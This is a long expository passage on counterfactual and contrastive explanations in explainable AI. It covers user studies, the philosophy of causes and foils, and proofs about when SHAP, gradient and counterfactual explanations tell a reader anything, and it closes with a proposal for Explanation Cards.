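"Earn 38" puts the applicant exactly on the cut-off, so an income of 37.9 would bring another refusal. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, and every combination within those ranges gets the desired output. An example for the lender's formula is "an income between 38 and 48 with at most two missed payments". This leaves some room for error and gives the applicant more information about how the formula behaves.

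*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit from counterfactual explanations. It cites a count that found only 7 percent of papers proposing a counterfactual method had tested it on users. The study recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw a SHAP feature attribution, a single-point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals described what would have made the model's price 50,000 lower.

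In the first 20 rounds, people given intervals came significantly closer to the true price than people given no explanation. People given single points (p = 0.079) or attributions (p = 0.163) did not. In the next 20 rounds, participants guessed both the true price and the model's prediction from the features alone, and no group did better than another. In the last 30 rounds, they chose between their own estimate and the model's. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but the difference disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden.

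Röber and colleagues describe intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Intervals beat no explanation, and single points only narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for doing so, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Intervals also didn't help people predict the model's output, which is a more direct test of understanding it. Relying on the model was generally sensible in this task, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The experiment did not vary the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether intervals would also have led people to follow a bad model.

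### Who picks the explanation

With these repairs, the provider must also decide how many options to offer, which features to freeze and how wide to make the ranges. Two honest lenders using the same model could send the same applicant different letters, both entirely true. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies the same weakness in the "principal reasons" that American credit law has long required lenders to give. Both kinds of explanation highlight some features and withhold others, and Barocas and colleagues judge them far more complex and subjective than they appear.

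A dishonest lender could choose a distance function that adds 100 for a change of race. The smallest change would then almost never include race, however heavily the model relies on it. An auditor could discover this by asking for the distance function. Manipulation of the model itself could be harder to spot. A search that stops at a nearby low point may reach a different one if it starts from a slightly different input. In principle, a provider could shape a model so that the search produces equally demanding advice for every group on ordinary records, but finds a much easier route to approval after a tiny alteration to the input. The provider could then make that alteration only for a favoured group. Every counterfactual in an audit might still be valid, so checking them one by one against the model would not expose the manipulation.

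Publishing the distance and the search method would at least let outsiders repeat the calculation, but it would not show which of several valid answers the applicant should have received.

### Properties that cannot all hold together

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can have every desirable property at once. They write nine properties as formal axioms and identify seven combinations that no method can satisfy for every model and every input.

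One of the combinations consists of success, novelty and strong validity. Success means the method always returns at least one explanation. Novelty means the explanation contains only values the person doesn't already have. Strong validity means everyone with those values gets a different output from the one being explained. For the refused applicant, "an income of 38" is new but not strongly valid, because a person with that income and three missed payments scores 13. "An income of 38 and no missed payments" is both new and strongly valid, because everyone with those values scores 19.

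With some other models, no change is strongly valid. Suppose a lender approves people who have either a guarantor or collateral but, because of a quirk in its data, refuses people who have both. An applicant with neither asks what would have helped. Adding a guarantor isn't strongly valid, because people who also have collateral are refused, and adding collateral fails for the same reason. Adding both leads to another refusal. The method must return either nothing or a weakly valid change, which only has to work for this applicant with everything else held fixed.

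No method can always return a non-empty explanation, give the same one to everybody with the same output, and use only values that are new to each of them. Under the lender's formula, for example, a standard refusal letter that said "earn 38" would give the refused applicant a new value, but not another refused applicant who already earns 38 and has three missed payments.

Amgoud and Cooper identify five types of counterfactual, which take two basic forms. A sufficient reason is a set of new values that would produce a different output, such as "earn 38". A necessary reason is the part of the existing input on which the output depends. In their example, a program recommends the beach if and only if the weather is hot. Heat is a necessary reason for the beach in every case, so this explanation is global. The program recommends the mountains to climbers in mild weather and to skiers in freezing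 weather, so there is no global necessary reason for recommending the mountains. Nearly all existing methods, though they use different distances and constraints, belong to a single family that produces local sufficient reasons.

### Whether a counterfactual gives a cause

Suppose the lender has picked a sensible distance and correctly reports that an income of 38 would have won the loan. The philosopher Samuel Baron argued in a 2023 article for The Conversation that this may not explain the refusal. Explaining an event requires knowing what caused it, and a bank that compares inputs with outputs learns only that income and credit score are correlated. On this view, the bank might be wrong to tell an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was too low.

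The objection seems too strong. A bank that changes one entry, holds the others fixed and runs the model again has performed an experiment, whereas a bank that only noticed in past decisions that richer people got more loans would have found a correlation. Interventionism, a theory associated with the philosopher James Woodward, uses the same test for a cause: X causes Y if changing X from outside, with the other variables held fixed, changes Y. Baron has since accepted that counterfactuals pass this test as far as they go. When several features must change to flip the output, those features are jointly a cause.

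The remaining criticism is that the list of causes may be incomplete. The refused applicant's missed payments were also a cause, since clearing them would have changed the result, but a search for the smallest change can leave them out. If the missed payments were a clerical error, an applicant who heard only about income would never think to check. Baron proposes giving people two lists, one of all the causes for those who want to contest the decision and one of practical options for those who want a better result. Compiling the first list could take a lot of computation, because a model with 20 features has more than a million possible groups of features to test, and each feature can take many values. Baron now leads a research project to develop new ways of explaining AI decisions from the same theory, which is described in the University of Melbourne's *An Interventionist Approach to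 Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

Stefan Buijsman, another philosopher, took a stricter requirement from Woodward, that an explanation must include a general rule covering both what happened and at least one case with a different outcome. One such rule is "With two missed payments, you need an income of at least 38." The statement "You would have got the loan with 38" gives only a single case, though most people will infer the rule from it and assume that 45 would also do. They would be right about the lender's formula, but a neural network might approve 38 and refuse 45. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) similarly argues that a satisfactory explanation must contain both counterfactuals and a causal equation that supports them. The house-price experiment only partly supports this, because intervals are closer to rules than single points are, yet they didn't improve people's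 predictions of the model.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, questions whether "cause" is the right word. A trained model is a mathematical function. It is a truth of arithmetic that 0.5 × 30 − 2 × 2 equals 11, and arithmetic has no causes. The computer that does the sum works by physical causes, but if a faulty chip displayed 12, the formula would still give 11. Buijsman therefore prefers to say that the output depends on the input. This changes little in practice, because running the model on an altered application is still the easiest way to find out which inputs the output depends on, provided that the program has no bugs and the hardware works.

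The model's output also depends on how people built the model, which no change to the application can reveal. Buijsman's example is face recognition that worked much worse for people with darker skin because the training images showed mostly light-skinned people. A more representative set of images reduced the gap. An applicant who asks why each missed payment deducts two points instead of one is also asking about how the model was built. The answer would have to come from the past loans or judgments the lender used to set the formula.

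## An exercise adviser that answers "why this rather than that?"

The lenders discussed so far could either approve or refuse a loan, so the only alternative a refused applicant could ask about was approval. Many systems choose among more options, and their users often have a particular alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an explanation works better when it addresses that alternative. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. The AI recommended pilates for one of these people, Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who exercises little, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities.

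Some participants then read a list of all the reasons for choosing pilates: it is gentle enough for Natalie, serves both of her goals and usually takes place indoors in a group. Others read that many people would choose resistance training for her, and that it may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. This second explanation left out her fitness and her preference for indoor groups, because these don't favour either exercise over the other.

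The program had to predict which exercise people would have in mind. Buçinca and colleagues had first asked 20 people to choose exercises for five characters each, without help from an AI. They fitted a formula to these 100 choices that scored each exercise on how well it suited a person's fitness, goals and preferences. For each new character, the program took the highest-scoring exercise other than the AI's own recommendation and presented it as the one many people would choose. The formula predicted choices only roughly. For people whose choices had not been used to fit it, it picked the preferred exercise out of a pair 69 percent of the time.

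To find the reasons, the program scored both exercises again, this time with weights learned from an expert on exercise, and subtracted one set of points from the other. With invented numbers, the result for Natalie might be:

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Muscle building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoor group setting | 2 | 2 | 0 |

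A positive difference is a reason for pilates, a negative one is a concession, and differences of zero are left out. The language model GPT-4 turned the result into prose and added linking facts, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

### Better choices afterwards, but not at the time

The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Each person chose exercises for five characters without support, then for 14 with whatever support their group received, and then for five more without support. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, adjusted for how well people did on the first five characters.

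| Support | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31 | 32 |
| AI with all its reasons | 58 | 39 |
| AI compared with the predicted choice | 56 | 47 |
| AI compared with a random exercise | 54 | 41 |
| AI compared with the participant's own first choice | 57 | 43 |

People who had read comparisons with the predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than people who had read full lists of reasons (p = 0.02). The gain was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The gain was larger among people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. They got 52 percent right, compared with 42 percent for low scorers.

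The results are less clear on whether the program has to guess the alternative correctly. Predicted choices did only marginally better than random ones (p = 0.09, after correction for multiple comparisons). The group whose own first choices were used for the comparison ought to have had the perfect alternative, but it did not do significantly better than the group with full lists, and it felt less competent than the group that read comparisons before choosing. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that random exercises did fairly well because most of the seven suited the characters in some way. In medicine, a randomly chosen treatment would often be an absurd alternative for the patient.

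None of the explanations protected people from bad advice. The AI was right on ten of the 14 tasks, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 71 percent, more than any group did. On the four tasks where it was wrong, people followed it 58 percent of the time, whether they had read all its reasons or a comparison with the predicted choice. Because of this over-reliance, people with AI support got 14 percent of these tasks right, compared with 29 percent for people without it. The experiment also measured skill only minutes later, so the gain may not last.

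### Fact and foil

Philosophers had studied questions of this form long before exercise advisers existed. Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". For Natalie, pilates is the fact and resistance training is the foil. Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from a puzzle about causes. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but normally only the spark explains it.

Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why the fact occurred rather than the foil must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose someone asks why a barn burned down today rather than yesterday. Oxygen was present on both days, so citing it doesn't answer the question, but citing today's spark does if there was no spark yesterday.

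The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this work to the attention of AI researchers, who had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its main finding was that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. They also expect one or two causes instead of a complete list, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. People who give explanations fit them to what they think the listener already believes.

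Miller's example of a crow and a magpie shows how a true explanation can fail to answer the user's question. Suppose a program labels a bird in a photograph a crow when the user expected a magpie. A list of crow features, such as a strong beak, dark wings and a black head, fits a magpie almost as well. The user needs to hear that the bird has no white feathers. Adding a list of magpie features would leave the user to find the difference. Miller makes the same complaint in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* about systems that answer a "why this rather than that?" question with two complete explanations.

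The right answer can change even when the output doesn't. Miller describes a program that identifies small animals from features like these:

| | Legs | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If the program labels an animal a beetle and the user asks why it isn't a spider, "it has six legs" is enough. Flies and bees also have six legs, so this doesn't prove the animal is a beetle, but it does rule out a spider. If the user asks why it isn't a fly, the answer has to mention the eyes, because the legs and wings don't distinguish the two. The importance of legs therefore depends on the question, and a single number can't capture it.

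Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber do not think every why-question has a foil. They make an exception for questions asked out of curiosity, when the person asking wants to follow an unbroken chain of causes. A developer trying to understand a new model may well be asking that kind of question.

### Another output, or another input

Miller later formally defined contrastive explanation using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one's value from the others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already defined an actual cause in such a model. Roughly, the cause and the event must both have occurred, the event would not have occurred if the cause's variables had taken certain other values, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous.

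Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of values for the same variable or variables, such as "two eyes rather than five". The first value must be part of a cause of the fact, and the second must be part of a cause of the foil in a situation where the foil occurs. The two values must differ, which is Lipton's condition, and the pair must cover every variable that passes these tests.

The definition has two versions because people ask about two kinds of contrast. "Why pilates rather than resistance training for Natalie?" contrasts the system's output with an alternative for the same input. The foil, resistance training, never happened, so the explainer has to work out what would have produced it or, as in the exercise adviser, compare the scores of the two options. "Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?" contrasts two inputs that received different outputs, so the explainer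 can compare two existing records and test which differences affect the model's output.

If a model can only approve or refuse, asking why it refused rather than approved is close to asking for a counterfactual explanation, because any change that removes the refusal also produces an approval. With seven exercises to choose from, the two questions differ. A small change to Natalie's record might lead the adviser to recommend swimming, but knowing this wouldn't help her understand anything about resistance training.

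### When another reason is waiting behind the first

An explanation can cite a real cause of a loan refusal and still omit the reason the applicant had no chance. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) gives the example of someone who is told that a system refused them a loan because their employment contract was too short. They are not told that the system learned from biased records and would have refused them anyway because of their ethnicity.

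In a simple version, the model refuses anyone whose contract runs for less than a year and everyone from one ethnic group. The applicant falls under both rules. If only the contract length or only the recorded ethnicity were different, the model would still refuse because of the other rule. The decision changes only if both change, so someone who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

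McDonnell compares this to a well-known case in philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw explains why the window broke at that instant rather than slightly later, but not why it broke rather than staying whole. Similarly, the short contract might explain why the model refused the applicant under the first rule rather than the second, but it can't explain why the model refused rather than approved them, because a longer contract would not have led to approval.

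McDonnell concludes that a good explanation should name its foil and pass two further tests. One, drawn from Woodward's interventionism, is that acting on the explanation should work. The applicant with the short contract is still refused the loan after finding a permanent job, so an explanation that cites only the contract fails this test. To pass, it would have to cite both the contract and the applicant's ethnicity as things that would need to be different. That would be absurd advice, but it would give the applicant strong grounds for a complaint.

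The link between cause and outcome should also be stable, meaning that it holds in a wide range of circumstances. Under the lender's formula from earlier, two missed payments change approval to refusal only for people who earn at least 30 but less than 38, while five do so for anyone who earns at least 30 but less than 50. "Because you missed five payments" is therefore a more stable explanation than "because you missed two", and it tells an applicant that a modest raise won't help.

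An explanation can also mislead by being too specific or too general. McDonnell borrows the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When she pecks at a scarlet patch, "because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one. An applicant told "because your contract runs for seven months" might likewise be misled into looking for an eight-month contract.

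The lender can still give a partial answer when the question names approval as the foil. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with an approved person from another ethnic group who has a permanent job. The applicant's short contract is a cause of the refusal and has no counterpart in the other person's case, so the lender can satisfy Lipton's condition by citing the contract alone. Miller's definition is stricter because it requires the lender to cite every such difference, including ethnicity.

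### Shorter answers from software agents

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, measured how much a foil can shorten an explanation. The developer of a BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent writes down its goals, the ways of reaching each goal and the conditions under which each is available, so the reasons for an action are already in the program.

One such agent fetches coffee. It can go to a shop, to the office of a colleague, Ann, or to the kitchen, which requires a staff card. It starts by picking up its own staff card. The full answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that Ann was not in her office, and that it preferred the kitchen to the shop. The answer to "Why your own card rather than a colleague's?" has only two parts, that its own card was available and that it preferred to use that one.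 This answer leaves out Ann and the shop because they don't affect which card the agent takes.

Winikoff ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated agents. Once the full explanations had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer, so the difference in length between the two kept growing.

A survey with 104 usable responses found mixed preferences between short, contrastive explanations and full ones. Participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Those who received contrastive explanations throughout trusted both systems more than those who received full ones, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67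 against 3.17 for the drone. In two situations, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation.

Winikoff's systems were behaving properly, so the extra trust was justified. Extra trust in a faulty system could be harmful, and the exercise experiment's results for wrong recommendations give little reason to think that a contrastive explanation would make people more cautious.

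### Guessing the foil

In one situation where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered why it hadn't flipped the pancake by throwing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that few participants had thought of throwing it, in which case the explanation answered a question most of them didn't have.

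People make this mistake too, sometimes on purpose. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that this was where the money was. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the story to introduce an experiment on how people work out which foil a questioner means. About 200 participants read 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose which alternative someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. A second group judged which of the same alternatives they expected to happen next, a third judged which was closest to what happened, and a fourth judged which could have happened instead.

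The last judgment correlated most strongly with the foils people chose, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. This is a problem for the many programs that use the model's nearest alternative as the foil, since that alternative may not be what surprised the user.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Each scene had three options, so random guessing would match people's most common answer in about five of the 15 scenes. Llama-3.1-70B matched it in 12, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in six and five. Newer models may well do better, but Besch and Gerstenberg advise stating the foil when asking a chatbot why.

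That isn't always practical. Miller accepts that getting a foil from the user may be difficult or impossible, and the exercise experiment suggests that people dislike having to commit to a choice and then reading why the AI's is better. When the user names no foil, Winikoff's program finds every action the agent could have taken instead and includes any reason that bears on at least one of them. This avoids guessing the wrong foil but makes the answer longer again. In medicine, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the treatment that clinical guidelines recommend as the foil, which is sensible if the clinician had that treatment in mind.

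### Choosing a convenient foil

Even a foil that the user recognises can steer them away from the right answer. On the four tasks where the adviser was wrong, the experimenters had it recommend the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and compare that with their second most likely wrong choice. Both options were wrong, so a participant who weighed them carefully and took the better one still got the task wrong. Buçinca and colleagues think this may be why the comparisons didn't reduce over-reliance, and they propose testing foils that are better than the AI's suggestion.

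In that case the poor foil was a side effect of the design, but an organisation could choose one deliberately. Miller notes that an explainer who mainly wants to win trust may favour a persuasive explanation over the true cause. Besch and Gerstenberg raise the more innocent possibility that explainers may lean towards foils they have a good answer for.

Suppose the lender's formula also deducted 4 points from everyone in one ethnic group. An applicant from that group with an income of 30 and no missed payments would score 11 instead of 15, and the lender would refuse the loan. The lender could then compare the applicant with an approved member of the same group who earns 40, has no missed payments and scores 16. They differ only in income, so the explanation "your income was lower" would be true without mentioning ethnicity. It would also satisfy both Lipton's condition and Miller's, and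 pass McDonnell's test that acting on it should work. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, call for interactive explanations that make it easier to contest automated decisions. If the applicant could choose the comparison, they could ask about someone outside the group with the same income and payment record. That person would score 15 and get the loan, so the lender could cite only the deduction as the difference.

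## A mathematical test of whether an explanation tells the reader anything

An applicant who is told that an income of 38 would have won the loan still doesn't know whether 45 would have too, or whether somebody with a nearly identical record would get the same advice. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when a reader can safely draw conclusions about such cases. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model behaves on other inputs more than the output alone does. They prove that most popular local explanations fail this test when the reader knows nothing about how complicated the model is.

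### Narrowing down the possible models

The reader starts with a set of models they consider possible, which Günther and colleagues call F. Suppose the refused applicant knows that the lender's score has the form

score = a × income − b × missed payments

but doesn't know a or b. F then contains one formula for every pair of numbers. Learning the output makes the set smaller. The applicant has an income of 30, two missed payments and a score of 11, so only formulas with 30a − 2b = 11 remain. Here are three of them:

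| a | b | Score of the applicant | Score of the same person earning 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 11 | 17 |

Now the lender adds a feature attribution showing that the applicant's income lowered the score by 5 points compared with the average income of 40. A difference of ten thousand euros therefore changes the score by 5 points, so a is 0.5 and b is 2. Only one formula is left, so the applicant can work out everybody's score.

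In general, for a model f and an input x₀, the two smaller sets are

F_predict = all functions g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all functions in F_predict that would also receive the same explanation at x₀

To compare the two sets of functions, Günther and colleagues imagine drawing a random sample of other inputs and listing the patterns of outputs that each set could produce on it. An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which it rules out a pattern that was possible before. In the example, a sample of one other person is enough, because somebody with an income of 40 and two missed payments could have scored 15 or 17 before the explanation but can only score 16 after it. If every pattern remains possible on practically every finite sample, the explanation is uninformative. The August 2025 version of the paper instead compared how well the two sets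 could fit random labels. Günther and colleagues changed the definition in November 2026, partly because the new one is easier to interpret.

### True explanations that rule nothing out

The explanation "Your score is 11 because the model's output for you is 11" is perfectly faithful, but it makes F_explain the same as F_predict. The two sets are also the same if the lender just names the largest number in the application, because that number doesn't depend on the model. Günther and colleagues call such explanations trivial.

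An explanation can be non-trivial and still useless. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, such as "Is the income below 35?", and gives the same score to everyone with the same answers. Its score is therefore flat except for sudden jumps at the cut-offs in the questions. If the lender reports how steeply the score rises at the applicant's income of 30, the reported slope will almost certainly be zero. This rules out only trees that jump at exactly 30. A tree that jumps at 29.999 instead is still possible, and it gives the same scores to a sample of other applicants unless one of them has an income between 29.999 and 30. In that case, a tree that jumps even closer to 30 will give the same scores. So F_explain is smaller than F_predict but allows all the same patterns.

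How much an explanation tells a reader also depends on what the reader already knows. A reader who knows that the score is a weighted sum learns the whole formula from its slopes. If that reader also knows that every weight is 1, they learn nothing new from the slopes.

### A slope and a point three units away

Suppose a model uses a single feature and approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One person scores 0.2, and the explanation given is that the slope at that point is 0.1, meaning that near that point the score rises by 0.1 per unit of the feature. If the slope were the same everywhere, a person whose feature was 3 units lower would score 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and be refused.

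If the curve may bend freely, nothing justifies drawing a straight line. The model might be

score = 0.2 + 0.0001 × sin(1000 × d)

where d is the distance from the person's value. The slope at the person's value is exactly 0.1, but the score never moves more than 0.0001 away from 0.2, so the model would still approve the person 3 units to the left.

The proof for smooth functions in general uses the same method. Take any sample of other inputs and any function g that gives the person a score of 0.2. Draw a region around the person small enough to contain none of the sample. Close to the person, replace g with the true model, and join the two smoothly inside the region. The new function has the right score and slope at the person, but it agrees with g on the entire sample. The explanation is therefore compatible with any pattern of scores on the sample.

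Limiting how steep the curve can be doesn't help, since the sine curve is never steeper than 0.1. What helps is a limit on how quickly the slope changes, which the second derivative measures. Suppose the reader knows that it never exceeds 0.02 in size. Over a distance d, the score can then stray from the straight line by at most

½ × 0.02 × d²

At 3 units this is 0.09, so the score lies between −0.19 and −0.01 and the model certainly refuses. The sine curve is no longer possible, because its second derivative reaches 100.

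The same bound shows how far the reader can trust the slope. One unit to the left, the score is at least 0.09, which means approval. Two units to the left, it lies between −0.04 and 0.04, so the decision could go either way. Refusal is certain from about 2.8 to 7.2 units, but beyond that the curve could bend back up enough for approval. The reader also needs to know the value of the limit, because if it were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the score at 3 units could be anything from −1.0 to 0.8.

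### What other explanations require

Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation. One of them, the anchor, is a rule that gives a range of inputs and the share of them that get the same decision. For the refused applicant, an anchor would be "the lender refuses everyone who earns less than 38 and has missed at least two payments", where the share is 100%.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows the model is |
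|---|---|---|
| Slopes (gradient) | any smooth function, even with limited steepness | a function with limited steepness and limited bending |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per feature | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that merely changes the decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
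| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The SHAP result is the most surprising, because SHAP takes distant inputs into account. But a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with that person. If the features are continuous, a random sample will contain nobody who shares a value with them. A deep tree can therefore give everyone in the sample any scores at all without changing the person's SHAP values, as long as its scores elsewhere are adjusted to keep the average the same.

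This happens even with additive models, for which SHAP works best. In a model like the one for pneumonia, a patient's SHAP value for age is the height of the age curve at that patient's age, relative to the curve's average. If the curve may jump anywhere, knowing its height at 60 doesn't help predict its height at 61. A doctor who can see the whole curve can read the height at any age directly.

Limiting a tree's depth helps because it limits the number of different outputs. A tree with at most ten yes-or-no questions per person has at most 1,024 different outputs. Matching a large enough sample can require all of them, and the tree may then be unable to match the explanation too.

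Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. Günther and colleagues consider two features that always have the same value in the data. SHAP also runs the model on inputs where the two differ, so the attribution can depend on inputs that never appear in the data.

Collecting more explanations does not help either. Any finite number of slopes, SHAP values or counterfactuals is still uninformative for the flexible models in the table, because each one constrains only a negligible part of the input space. This is a warning for anyone who pools attributions from many patients, but it concerns only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less probable than others.

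### The nearest counterfactual and any other

If the applicant knows the form of the lender's formula, an ordinary counterfactual is informative. An income of 38 would have raised the score from 11 to at least 15, so an extra eight thousand euros adds at least 4 points, and a must be at least 0.5. That eliminates the first formula in the earlier table. If the applicant doesn't know the form, the counterfactual gives only the decision for one set of inputs. The model might approve an income of 38 and refuse both 37.9 and 38.1.

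A limit on how steeply the score can change is useful here, provided the lender also reports the counterfactual's score. Suppose the cut-off is 0, the counterfactual scores 0.3 and the score never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of distance between inputs. The model must then approve every input within 3 units of the counterfactual.

If the lender can guarantee that no closer input would have changed the decision, the explanation is informative however complicated the model is, because the applicant learns that the model refuses every input in a whole region around their own. But inputs outside that region matter more to someone planning what to do next. The applicant learns that an income of 37 would have failed, but not whether 39 would succeed. The nearest counterfactual also has no safety margin, because the model refuses the inputs right next to it that are slightly closer to the applicant.

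In practice, lenders can rarely guarantee this. Programs search for counterfactuals with methods that may miss the nearest one, as Wachter and colleagues' method can, so Günther and colleagues place practical counterfactuals in the weaker category. They also place a search that changes only one feature at a time in that category, even if it finds the smallest such change. Their definition seems too strict in this case. An applicant who hopes for a raise and expects nothing else to change wants to know what would happen if only their income differed. The definition doesn't count that information, because it counts only what the reader learns about randomly drawn people, and a random sample contains nobody who matches the applicant exactly in every feature but income.

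### Whether trained models are this irregular

The negative results require only that the reader can't rule out extremely irregular models. The model a bank has trained may be much smoother. Günther and colleagues give a single illustration of a real model that isn't smooth, a random forest (a model that combines many trees) whose decision flips back almost as soon as the input moves away from the counterfactual.

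In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved an earlier impossibility result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the output's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the one being explained. In both methods, the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline's output, as the lender's did, and in an additive model each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. The theorem covers every method with these two properties. Suppose a rule uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise at least 70 percent of the cases where the output rises, it can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 30 percent of those where it falls, which is no better than tossing a weighted coin.

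For example, suppose a model has one feature, with baseline values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a person's value is 0. Whether the score equals the feature or its negative, the person's score and the average score are both 0, so the attribution is 0. But to raise their score, the person would need to increase the feature in the first model and decrease it in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 inputs per network, they tested whether attributions could predict if increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tables, plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better, which the researchers attributed to the simplicity of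 the networks. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The results for direction partly reflect the rule used to read the attributions, which took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. By that rule, the refused applicant's attribution of −5 for income would suggest that earning more would lower the output, even though the formula is smooth. The −5 means that the applicant earns less than average. The rule for sensitivity used only the size of the attribution, which avoids this error, so its poor results are stronger evidence against SHAP.

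People can also learn from explanations that count as uninformative under the theorems, as they did in Wang and Yin's experiment. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern what a reader can be sure of. A guess based on an ordinary, fairly smooth model will often be right. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, but object to relying on them when the stakes are high.

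The framework also covers only tabular data, and its proofs assume continuous features, whereas loan applications include many yes-or-no answers and small counts that many people share. Nor does it measure how informative an explanation is. An explanation passes if it determines the decision in a region of any size, even one too small for anyone to aim for. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient.

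### Explanation Cards

A provider can examine its own model and report what it finds. If a lender reports a slope of 0.1 and adds that the slope changes by at most 0.02 per unit within 3 units of the applicant, the reader has the number that was missing from the worked example. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes accompanying an explanation with a short text that states which conclusions the explanation supports.

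In one of their examples, a bank refuses a 32-year-old's loan application and advises the applicant to save more, which will take two years. The counterfactual behind this advice compared two records with the same age, so it doesn't show whether the advice will still work at 34. That depends on whether the counterfactual is stable. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, and a counterfactual is stable if it lies inside one and not on its edge. If the range for age reaches 34, the advice will still work.

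A related property is monotonicity, which means that going further than the advice also works. Under the lender's formula, "earn 38" is monotonic because any higher income would also do, but it isn't stable because 37.9 fails. "Earn 40" is stable, as the lender approves everyone who earns more than 38 and has missed at most two payments. A card can also describe stability around the input, where the model refuses people with similar records and the same change would help them. Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative for any continuous function. Monotonicity in one feature isn't enough, because it covers only a single line of inputs.

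The sample cards contain conditions that applicants would be unlikely to guess. The advice on the loan card holds as long as the applicant saves enough and does not open a checking account. Another card, for a person whom a model predicts to have a low income, recommends getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice still holds if the person works more than 32 hours, but not if their education goes beyond a master's. A reader of these conditions may reasonably doubt the model.

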